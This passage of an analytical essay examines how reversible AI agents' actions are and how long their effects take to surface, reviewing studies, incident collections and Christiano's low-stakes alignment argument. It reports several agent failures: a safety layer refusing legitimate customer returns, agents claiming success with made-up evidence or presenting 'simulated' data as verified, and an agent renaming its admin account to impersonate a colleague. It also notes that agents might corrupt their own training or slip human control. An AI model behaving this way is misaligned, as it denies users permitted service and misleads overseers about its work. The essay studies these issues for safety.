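One of the paper's own experiments, which restricted POLAR to tier T1 (exact reversal by another tool), suggests that this happened. The airline file contains no T1 entries, so this version could never find an undo path and blocked nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments, so searching for an undo path added no measurable benefit over refusing changes.

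Refusing an irreversible action is also harmful when the customer has a good reason for the request. In the retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it counts as T5. It blocked returns 150 times for one of the two strongest models. These blocks probably explain much of the loss in retail, though the block records can't prove it.

POLAR's written reasons are still useful because a developer who sees that the program keeps blocking returns can correct one entry in the file. A language model's overall risk score is harder to correct this way. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for consent instead of refusing, but their surviving records were too incomplete to show how well it worked.

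### The cost of changing a plan

Reversibility also matters when the agent has made no mistake but the user now wants something else. As the first section explained, Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how easily the agent can change course. Under their rule, the agent goes back only as far as the earliest conflicting step that has no exact undo. Stopping at a later step would leave the conflict in place, and going back further would discard good work.

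The proof assumes that undoing more steps never costs less. That is usually true, but it can fail, for example when a hotel charges less to cancel a whole group booking than to cancel several rooms separately.

On the paper's benchmark, StreamBench, a language model scored the quality of each result from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.78 steps. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance, but discarded an average of 11.41 steps. Carrying on under the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78, and ignoring the change scored 1.99. An agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79.

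The saving in discarded steps is clear, but the gain in quality is less certain. When the paper breaks the scores down by the share of tools that are read-only or reversible, carrying on did as well as the rule at 100% and 25%, and slightly better at 50%. The scores for carrying on in this breakdown have an average of 3.09, well above the overall 2.78, so they may come from a different set of runs. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08) and below starting again (2.48).

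The timing of the change also favoured the rule. In the main experiment, the user's new request always arrived immediately after the first step that conflicted with it, so the rule had almost nothing to discard. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate simulation that didn't use a real language model. When the request came equally early, starting again discarded about 11 times as many steps as the rule did. When it came after the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible steps, starting again discarded less than 4 times as many. The rule still discarded fewer steps, but people who notice a problem late can expect a smaller saving than the headline figure of 14.6 times.

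None of these three schemes rates delay, and that simulation is the closest any of them comes to studying it. Waghmare and Sufi's records can include an undo window but have no entry for when an effect will show. POLAR checks whether an undo path exists now, not whether it will still exist when someone needs it. Zhai and colleagues' classes don't change with time.

Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of a reversible action, and switching off renewal for a web address fits that description. POLAR would probably place it in T1 with a score near 1, and Waghmare and Sufi's conditions point to R1. All three schemes would therefore let the agent go ahead. The R1 policy of notifying the user afterwards offers the best protection, because it tells someone about the change six weeks before the booking page disappears. It works only if the notice also says when the registration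 lapses.

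## Estimating the delay before an effect is seen

The grocery company has to decide how long to keep its backups without knowing which mistakes an agent will make. The right length depends on how long a mistake could take to show. No published scheme gives that delay in days, so someone has to estimate it. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | What it needs | Where it works best | Where it fails |
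|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment by an expert or a language model | A description of the call, its arguments and the system it changes | A first guess for any action | Long delays, because people rarely learn how those turned out |
| The receiving system's timetable | Statement dates, expiry dates, report schedules | Payments and renewals | Effects that wait for a person to do something, and faults nobody knows about |
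| Records of past incidents | The dates of the action, the first visible effect and the discovery | Mistakes that a company makes often and logs itself | Mistakes that nobody found, and records without dates |
| Faults planted in a test system | A realistic copy of the system and observers who don't expect the faults | Faulty code and wrong settings | Effects that take years or need real customers |

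### Judgment and timetables

Experts' intuitions about delay come mostly from cases where the effect shows quickly. A programmer who takes a server offline by mistake hears about it within minutes, and after a few such mistakes can predict the delay well. But one who leaves a folder open to anyone with the link may have changed jobs before a stranger opens it, and so never learn how long the effect took. Experts are therefore likely to underestimate delays. A language model may have the same bias, since the accounts it learned from describe mistakes that somebody discovered.

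Language models matched people's reversibility labels in at most about two-thirds of cases, and nobody has run a similar test for delay. The nearest evidence is from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs by coding agents and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs, or 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the run was lost. Predicting when a customer will notice a changed setting is probably harder, because the model could read every command in those opening steps, but an agent's log doesn't show what the customer is doing.

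A timetable gives a much better estimate where one exists. The agent that switched off renewal of the web address could have looked up the expiry date and reported a delay of exactly six weeks. For the tool in general, the timetable gives a range of delays. If an address renews once a year and the agent might switch renewal off on any day, the lapse is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 365 days. The median delay is about six months, and one lapse in ten comes more than 328 days after the switch-off.

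A timetable doesn't show when anyone will look, and it can't help with the photographer's link, because no schedule determines when she forwards it.

### What incident collections record

Records of past incidents could provide real delays if they included the dates when the agent acted, when the effect first became visible and when someone recognised the problem. Computer-security specialists already have a standard form for break-ins, with fields for the time until the victim discovered the intrusion and the time until they contained it. The permitted answers include "never" and "unknown".

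The large collections of AI incidents don't appear to record how long each incident took to discover. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the core fields of the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run collection, include an approximate date of occurrence but no date of discovery. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection specifically for agents, with 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The agent itself acted in 380 of them. In 92 of the 487, nobody had attacked the system, so these events are close to the mistakes discussed here. The registry records what triggered each event, how it became public and whether it harmed anyone, but not how long it took to discover. Public accounts also gave too little detail to code reversibility. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for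 agents, warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into 9,001 AI incidents, and the sources stated when the harm began for 4,276 of them. The date under which a database listed an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm started, where both dates were known. The middle half of these delays ranged from 5 to 485 days, but they don't measure how long it took to discover the harm.

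That lag includes the time editors took to add the case, which can be months, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). It is counted from the harm, not from the action that caused it. When a source gave only a year for the start of the harm, Allmendinger and colleagues used 1 January, which lengthens the lag. At best, the 117 days are a loose upper limit on how long people took to notice harm in the cases that reached a database.

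In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) recorded detection times for 36 AI failures documented in court papers, regulators' filings and company reports. The median was 72 hours overall, 2 hours for failures of servers and other infrastructure, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the tests meant to catch other failures. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 as "silent", meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through a complaint, an audit or a manual check.

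The contrast between the two kinds of failure is plausible, but the reported hours are questionable. By Bajaj's definition, a silent failure is discovered "weeks to months later". If that were true of 19 of the 36 cases, the overall median could not be three days. Bajaj also assigned the times alone, since the second person, who checked a sample, labelled only the type of failure. Many of the cases don't involve an agent's action, such as a lawyer's filing of invented citations from ChatGPT and the failure of the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999.

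Surveys are even weaker evidence. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. It reported that detection and response took hours or even days. These times are based on respondents' memories, combine two delays that have different causes, and exclude incidents that respondents hadn't discovered.

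*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a larger count published by the security company Cyera, identified 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev found these cases by filtering 7,246 public reports with a language model and then reviewing them manually. Twenty-three of the cases involved damage that was not immediately visible, such as invented records that passed as real data or test results that hid broken code.

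This count comes from a vendor and is best treated as a list of cases for somebody else to check. Its three categories add up to 218 cases, although the total given is 188, and the article doesn't explain the overlap. The article also reports that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered all of it a month before the article appeared. It gives no discovery times, but the 23 hidden cases would still be a good place to start collecting them, because a researcher could ask each organisation when the agent acted and when somebody found out.

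Reports required by law won't necessarily show the full delay. In the US, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles within five days, but NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, counts those days from when the company receives notice of the crash. This hardly matters for a crash, but for the grocery company's reset settings, a similar rule would leave out the 24 days before anyone understood the complaints.

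Even with better dates, the records would still leave out mistakes that nobody found, as the data on software bugs do. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systematically underreported, and a slow, subtle effect is less likely to make the news than a deleted database. A company's own logs are probably the best source of past delays, since they include cases that aren't newsworthy.

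### Planting faults on purpose

Someone who plants a fault knows that it exists and when it started, even if nobody ever notices it. A collection of past incidents can't provide this information about faults that nobody noticed.

Suppose the grocery company copies its ordering system, replays a month of old orders through the copy and resets the substitution setting on 50 accounts. It can then record when the first wrong item appears in an order and whether any alert fires. It can also move the copy's clock forward to the next billing run, so an effect that would take three weeks to appear shows up in an afternoon.

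Tests on a copy of the system can't speed up the steps that depend on people. The copy has no customers to complain about soy milk and no support staff to mistake the complaints for packing errors. To time those steps, a company has to plant a harmless mistake in the real organisation. The letting agency could open a folder of invented passport scans to anyone who has the link, then time how long its staff take to notice the setting. If it announces the test, staff will check their folders and the measured delay will be too short.

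The choice of faults matters as much as the realism of the system. Testers who plant mostly crashes, which are easy to think of, will measure short delays because crashes are also easy to see. Mistakes that agents have already made are a better source of faults. For example, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) starts from the losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and studies what happens when an agent's mistaken statements reach the database itself. It examines the damage, but testers could use a similar set-up to time the effects.

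### Counting the effects that nobody has seen yet

Some effects won't have appeared when a test ends. Each such case is a *censored observation*, meaning the tester knows only that the delay is longer than the time spent watching.

Suppose testers plant ten faults. They see effects from four of them, on days 1, 1, 3 and 20. They stop watching the other six on days 5, 5, 10, 30, 30 and 30, having seen no effect. The median of the four observed delays is 2 days, which is too short because it leaves out the six faults that look slowest. If the testers count those six effects as appearing on the day they stopped watching, the median rises to 7.5 days, which is still too short.

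The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 and which medical researchers use for survival times, keeps each fault in the count for as long as somebody was watching it. On each day when an effect appears, the share still unseen is multiplied by

1 − (effects seen that day) / (faults still being watched)

| Day | Faults still being watched | Effects seen | Share still unseen |
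|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525 |

Seven faults have shown no effect after day 3. Observation ends for three of them by day 10, so only four are left on day 20, and the one effect that appears that day counts for more than each earlier one. After day 20, the estimated share of faults with no effect yet stays at 0.525. It never falls to one half, so the estimated median delay for all ten faults is more than 30 days.

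The Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 70% of the faults would still be unseen after a week. A company that looked only at the four visible delays might wrongly think that keeping its backups for a week was enough.

Ten faults are too few for a firm answer. A standard 95% confidence interval for the final share runs from about 0.15 to 0.80, so the true median could well be under 30 days. The estimate also can't show what happens after day 30, including whether the remaining effects will ever appear.

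The method assumes that the time at which watching stops is unrelated to how long an effect takes to appear. This is reasonable if watching stopped on days 5 and 10 because the test servers were due to close, but not if a tester gave up on the faults that looked harmless, since those may be the slowest to show. At one extreme, if all three effects that were no longer being watched would have appeared the day after watching stopped, half of the ten would have shown by day 6 and only three would remain unseen on day 30. At the other, if none of the three would have appeared by day 30, six would remain unseen.

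The calculation also requires knowing that all ten actions were faulty. In ordinary work, an action with no visible bad effect is usually correct, and including thousands of those would make the estimated delay far too long. The method therefore works better on planted faults, or mistakes that an audit has confirmed, than on a company's general log of agent activity.

### Delay inside an agent's run

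Researchers have timed mistakes more closely within an agent's run, where the log records every step. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions or writing programs. For each run, Claude identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, the point where the failure surfaced, and anything in between that contradicted the mistake.

Across the 88 runs in the larger of the two collections, faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. In steps, the median gap was only 5.5, though the longest was 126.

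The gap is less informative than it looks. The "symptom" was defined as the final answer or the end of the run, so a fault that enters early almost automatically has a long gap. Some runs also ended by accident. In 16 of the 29 longer runs, the surrounding software produced the final answer itself, typically after a content filter had cut off the agent in charge. The delays in those runs look more like censored observations than completed ones.

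In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in text that an agent had received and never mentioned. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An effect can be observable before an agent notices it. In 32 runs the contrary evidence was already there when the fault entered, so the time to observable effect was zero and nearly all of the delay was time to notice. A better display of the evidence would not obviously have shortened that delay, because the agents already had the evidence in front of them. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error.

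Claude made these judgments alone, and no human annotated the same runs to measure agreement. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allows a partial check. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 52 runs. It was earlier than theirs by any amount in 37, which fits Claude's instructions to look for the first fault. The share of runs with contrary evidence has no such check, and an annotator who knows how a run ended may find warnings that were not obvious at the time.

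Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 coding-agent runs, but their timings come only from the 1,184 that failed. The timings start at the error that decided the failure, which was not always the first. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that the first error usually comes early and its symptoms much later, so their citation needs correcting on both points.

Those runs paired seven models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three agent programs on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels. The decisive error came at a median of step 7. The agent never recovered after about step 12, and the first visible sign came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built a website in the wrong place and saw the first error message at step 23.

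These three points match the quantities in the undo-window relation. The interval from the error to the point of no return is the run's undo window, and in the typical failed run the effect became visible too late to use it. The median window was only one step, even though the median error (step 7) and the median point of no return (step 12) are five steps apart, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference within runs.

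The median of step 16 has the censoring problem from the worked example, because it leaves out runs that ended without showing a sign. Zhao and colleagues also report that 72% of failed runs received an error signal. If those are the runs behind the median, only about 36% of all failed runs had shown a sign by step 16, and the true median is later.

Agents received error signals at nearly the same rate in successful and failed runs, but they responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent then claimed success with made-up evidence, which would also delay the user's discovery of the failure. The models are from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

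None of this measures delay in the world. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a system that anyone else used, and they conclude that studying effects of that kind requires different data or planted faults. They separately describe one such case, in which an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with the account still renamed. In a real company, the new name would have been visible in the staff directory immediately, and the real Alex might have discovered it days later, when messages went astray. The run's log covers only the 22 minutes, so it can't show a delay of that length.

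### Writing the estimate down

As with code deployments, a range of delays is more useful than a single number. Estimators can provide one by giving the share of effects likely to show by each of several dates, and the share that may never show. Reviewers can then check these estimates against later results. If an estimator is well calibrated, about one effect in ten will not have shown by the date given for nine-tenths of them.

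The estimate also has to name the observer, since no single party can see every possible sign of harm, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. With invented figures, the entry for the photographer's link might read:

| Observer | Effect | Estimated delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff, on the sharing page | The folder is open to anyone with the link | Seconds | How the file service works |
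| Agency staff, in the access records | An outsider opens the passport scans | 10% within 90 days, 25% within a year, otherwise later or never | Judgment |
| A tenant | Someone misuses the passport details | Unknown, possibly years | None |

The second row would be useless as a single number, because its median of "more than a year" suggests that nobody needs to hurry. The full estimate shows that of the 25 visits expected in the first year for every 100 such links, 15 come after day 90. If the agency reviews its open links every 90 days and closes the ones it doesn't need, it prevents at least those 15.

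## Why the ratings differ from task duration

Estimating a delay takes effort, and task duration is often already known, so it would be convenient to use duration instead. The table lists one mistake of each kind from earlier sections, along with the time an agent might have spent on the work. Each row follows the harmful effect and names someone who could see it. A dagger (†) marks a value that is invented or based on an invented date.

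| Action | Agent time | Time to observable effect | What decides the delay | Undo window | What decides the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the plumber twice by card | 1 minute† | Seconds, for the household | How fast the card issuer shows pending charges | 80 days† | The statement date, plus 60 days under Regulation Z |
| Emailing Priya the wrong appointment time | 10 seconds† | 3 days†, for the company | The date of the appointment | None after delivery, though a correction works until she needs to leave† | When Priya reads the correction |
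| Releasing a page that resets a customer setting | 20 minutes† | 4 days†, for a customer | When an item the customer ordered runs out | 30 days† for the settings | How long the company keeps backups |
| Opening a folder to anyone with the link | 5 seconds† | 5 months†, for the agency | When somebody forwards the link | The same 5 months† | When somebody opens the passport scans |

Sorting the four cases by agent time puts the folder first and the web page last, while sorting them by delay puts the card payment first and the folder last. Four hand-picked cases can't show how duration and delay are related in general, and nobody appears to have timed both for a large sample of agent actions. The columns on what decides each value are better evidence, because bank rules, appointment dates and backup policies have nothing to do with how fast the agent works.

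### The worker and the receiving system

A task's duration depends on who does it. A fix that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could take an outside contractor between 50 minutes and three hours, based on the range that Kwa and colleagues found. If the fix breaks the monthly billing job, the fault shows on billing day no matter who wrote it.

The worker has some influence on delay, because different workers leave different mistakes. An agent that runs the tests and repairs any failures will mostly leave faults that the tests don't catch. A more capable agent may therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones that typically take longer to show. This is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

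Making the model faster shortens only part of the work. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time. The rest went on tool calls, such as tests and builds, and on idle gaps. With a model 2.5 times as fast, the night would have taken

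14.6 × (0.26/2.5 + 0.74) ≈ 12.3 hours

and with an infinitely fast one it would still have taken 10.8. Blahunka saved more by changing the set-up, which doubled the number of features in the next run. These are one developer's figures, and about 10% of the time may be in the wrong category.

An agent's speed does not change how long its effects take to show after it finishes. A model a hundred times faster would send the plumber the second $900 a few seconds sooner, but the card statement would still go out on day 20. Priya would still read her email at lunch, and an auditor would still review account changes every quarter.

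The exception is the time it takes to notice an effect, which a model can shorten. A model can read a bank statement the minute it arrives, while a household may take a week. But the model still has to wait for the bank to produce the statement.

### One action among many

A task's duration covers everything the agent did, and most of that may be harmless. In the 22-minute run that left an account renamed "Alex Turner", Wang and colleagues count 98 agent actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the message to the wrong colleague. (In the narrower sense used since the first section, only those two are actions.)

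If someone had stopped the agent when its 81 turns of waiting began, the run would have lasted about 17 steps and left the same two changes. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have ended the waiting but would not have corrected the account name.

Wang and colleagues list seven ways to measure a run's length, including tool calls, elapsed time, text processed and changes to outside systems, and conclude that no single step count defines a long task. The measures can differ greatly for the same work. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), although each decision is simple.

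The number of outside changes matters more to a rating than the other measures do, and what those changes are matters even more. At PocketOS, averaging over the agent's steps would have made the session look almost harmless despite the deletion, so a task should take the rating of its worst action.

That rule is easy to apply after a task but hard to apply before it, because agents choose their actions as they go. Nobody who read the task given to PocketOS's agent would have expected a deletion. The safest substitute, as with a token, is the worst action that the agent's tools and credentials permit, which at least doesn't depend on guessing what the agent will do.

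### Three clocks

Published task durations for AI agents can refer to how long the agent runs or to how long a person would need for the same work. Neither measures the delay before an action's effects show. The three are easy to confuse because they are all given in seconds, hours or days.

The February 2026 Anthropic study that rated a million tool calls also compared the first two. It timed *turns* in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The study cited METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

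METR's five hours measure a person's working time, while Claude Code's 42 minutes measure the agent's. METR's tests also ran without interruption, whereas Claude Code's users interrupt the agent and answer its questions. Anthropic states in a footnote that it doesn't draw conclusions by combining the two measures, but in the main text it concludes that they "together" suggest people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

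The longest turns don't support that conclusion by themselves. If the "several times faster" in METR's description of agents means seven, a 42-minute turn contains about

42 × 7 = 294 minutes

of human work, or 4.9 hours, which is almost exactly the time horizon. The conclusion may still be right about ordinary turns, since most are far shorter.

These figures are now out of date, and human time has changed most. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, Faisal (2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week,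 and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates, so "a week" is approximate.

Increasing task duration from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate. During those months, a household that relied on its card statement to see charges still had to wait for the next statement.

Human time also depends heavily on which tasks are measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined data that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside the companies. According to Faisal's summary, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. The stricter 80% success rate accounts for part of the gap between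 16 minutes and a working week, but it usually shortens a horizon by a factor of only four to six.

Later evidence on agent time is more about actions than minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, including steps that only read files. In an extreme case, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026) describes a single prompt that kept an agent and its helpers running for 23 hours, about 33 times as long as the 42 minutes. We can't tell from one developer's account how common such runs are.

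The kind of work also changed between October and April. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. More of the agents' work may therefore have had effects outside the session, and a measure of session length would not have shown this change.

None of these studies measured the delay before an effect showed. If an agent opens a folder in the first five seconds of a 45-second turn and the effect shows five months later, neither Anthropic's figures nor METR's include those five months.

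### A two-second grant

Suppose a large letting agency's AI agent gives each outside photographer a guest account on the agency's file service. The service provides guest accounts free for 90 days and then charges $10 a month for each. An ordinary link would have been free. Creating an account takes the agent 2 seconds, and the first charge appears after 90 days. The ratio of delay to agent time is

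90 × 24 × 60 × 60 / 2 = 3,888,000

A deployment can have a low ratio of delay to task duration. If an agent works for 42 minutes on a change that crashes the site two minutes after release, the ratio is about 0.05.

The ratio of delay to task duration illustrates that duration doesn't predict delay, but it would make a poor rating. If a faster model created the account in one second instead of two, the ratio would double to 7,776,000, although the agency would be no worse off. The 90-day delay is worth recording by itself.

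The same grant becomes more serious when the agent repeats it. At 40 accounts a day, the number created before the first charge appears is

40 × 90 = 3,600

which represents only two hours of the agent's working time, spread over three months. METR's definition of a task would not register the build-up either. Solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could split the problems between them. By the same reasoning, the 3,600 grants are a two-second task done 3,600 times.

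How much harm this does depends on what can still be undone. If the agency sees the first charges on day 90 and cancels every account that day, it pays for the first 40, or $400. If it takes another 15 days to notice and cancel, the service will charge for 600 more accounts and the agent will create 600 more. The backlog is 3,600 guest accounts, and most of it is easy to clear. The harm would be much worse if each grant exposed a tenant's passport and someone had already viewed them.

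The figure also assumes that every grant takes exactly 90 days to show an effect. That suits a free trial but not effects that wait for people to do something. Suppose instead that the delays average 90 days but vary along an exponential curve, like the one that fitted the lifetimes of security flaws. The expected number of effects visible after *t* days is then roughly

40 × *t*² / (2 × 90)

for small *t*, and this reaches 1 after about two days, when the agent has made only 85 grants. With many repetitions, a few effects show early, and somebody who investigates the first one can stop the rest. Somebody who treats it as an isolated slip loses that advantage, as the grocery company's support staff did with the first complaints. For repeated actions, a fixed long delay can therefore be more dangerous than a variable one with the same average, because it gives no early warning.

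### Christiano's low-stakes bound

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related problem in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to isolate one part of making AI systems do what people want, which is finding a good objective to train them on. The essay therefore assumes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much. In that setting, if the system starts to behave badly, people can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

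The formal version uses three quantities. *T* is the total number of decisions. The most that any single decision can change the outcome, assuming the system makes good decisions ever after, is ρ (the Greek letter rho). The *latency*, *k*, is the number of decisions the system makes before it can have learned from a given one. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that had behaved well throughout, to be no more than a constant multiple of

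ρ × *k* × √*T*

Because the bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano argues that training continuously on a perfect objective would meet the goal. The mathematics guarantees this only for a simple class of learning problems, and for neural networks he gives a plausibility argument.

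In the guest account example, if a well-behaved agent would cancel an account after its first charge, one bad grant costs at most $10, so ρ is $10. If the agency retrains or corrects its agent every week, *k* is 40 × 7 = 280 grants. Then ρ*k* is $2,800, which a large agency can afford.

But *k* leaves out the 90 days. It measures how long people take to update the system once they have the data, and the argument assumes they can judge each decision from that data. If the agency learns that the accounts were a mistake only from the bill, weekly retraining will reinforce the habit for three months. The lag that matters is then closer to

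3,600 + 280 = 3,880 grants

and the ceiling on the damage rises to $38,800. The agency would really pay less, since it could cancel most of the accounts before the service charged for them. Retraining every day would cut *k* to 40 and barely change the total.

A long delay doesn't always add to the lag in this way. Someone who reads the file service's price list can judge the grant on the day the agent makes it, without waiting for a bill. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that bring no feedback for years, and so accepts the weaker aim of doing as well as a good system could expect to do with what is known at the time. This suggests that an agent's user can either shorten the delay or find a way to judge the action before its effects show.

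The bound accounts for reversibility through ρ. An action that a well-behaved agent could later undo with little loss has a small ρ, while leaking a salary list has a large one. Some permission changes violate the low-stakes assumptions. These require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control, and an agent that can make itself an administrator may be able to do both.

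Christiano also warns that low stakes for each decision don't make the whole situation safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what the pieces added up to, even though each piece might be visible immediately. Approving each action by its own rating would let every piece through, just as it would let through each of the 3,600 guest accounts. To catch either case, somebody has to count similar actions and work out their combined effect.

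### What duration is still good for

Longer tasks do give an agent more chances to do something permanent. A prompt that sets off 10 calls has about an 8% chance of causing an irreversible one, by the same calculation that gave a 100-call task a 55% chance. Both figures are rough, but more calls will usually mean more risk for the same agent doing the same kind of work.

Harder tasks may also get less review. Anthropic saw some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

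Both percentages are upper bounds, like the study's overall figure of 73%. If Claude overstated human involvement more for one kind of task, the true gap could be wider or narrower. The study also sorted tasks by complexity, which isn't the same as length. For example, screening ten thousand forum posts is simple but takes a long time.

However, the study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that users interrupted it more often too. Of the interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, so a long run can itself attract attention. A long run also leaves time to step in before the risky action, whereas a two-second grant is over before anyone can object.

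Duration is therefore a reasonable guide to how much there will be to review and how often someone should check on the agent while it works. It is particularly informative when a run takes much longer than expected, because extra length is often a sign of error. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. An alert on any run longer than twice its expected length would probably have caught the agent waiting for Alex Turner, but it would never go off for the guest accounts, which each take the agent the expected two seconds.
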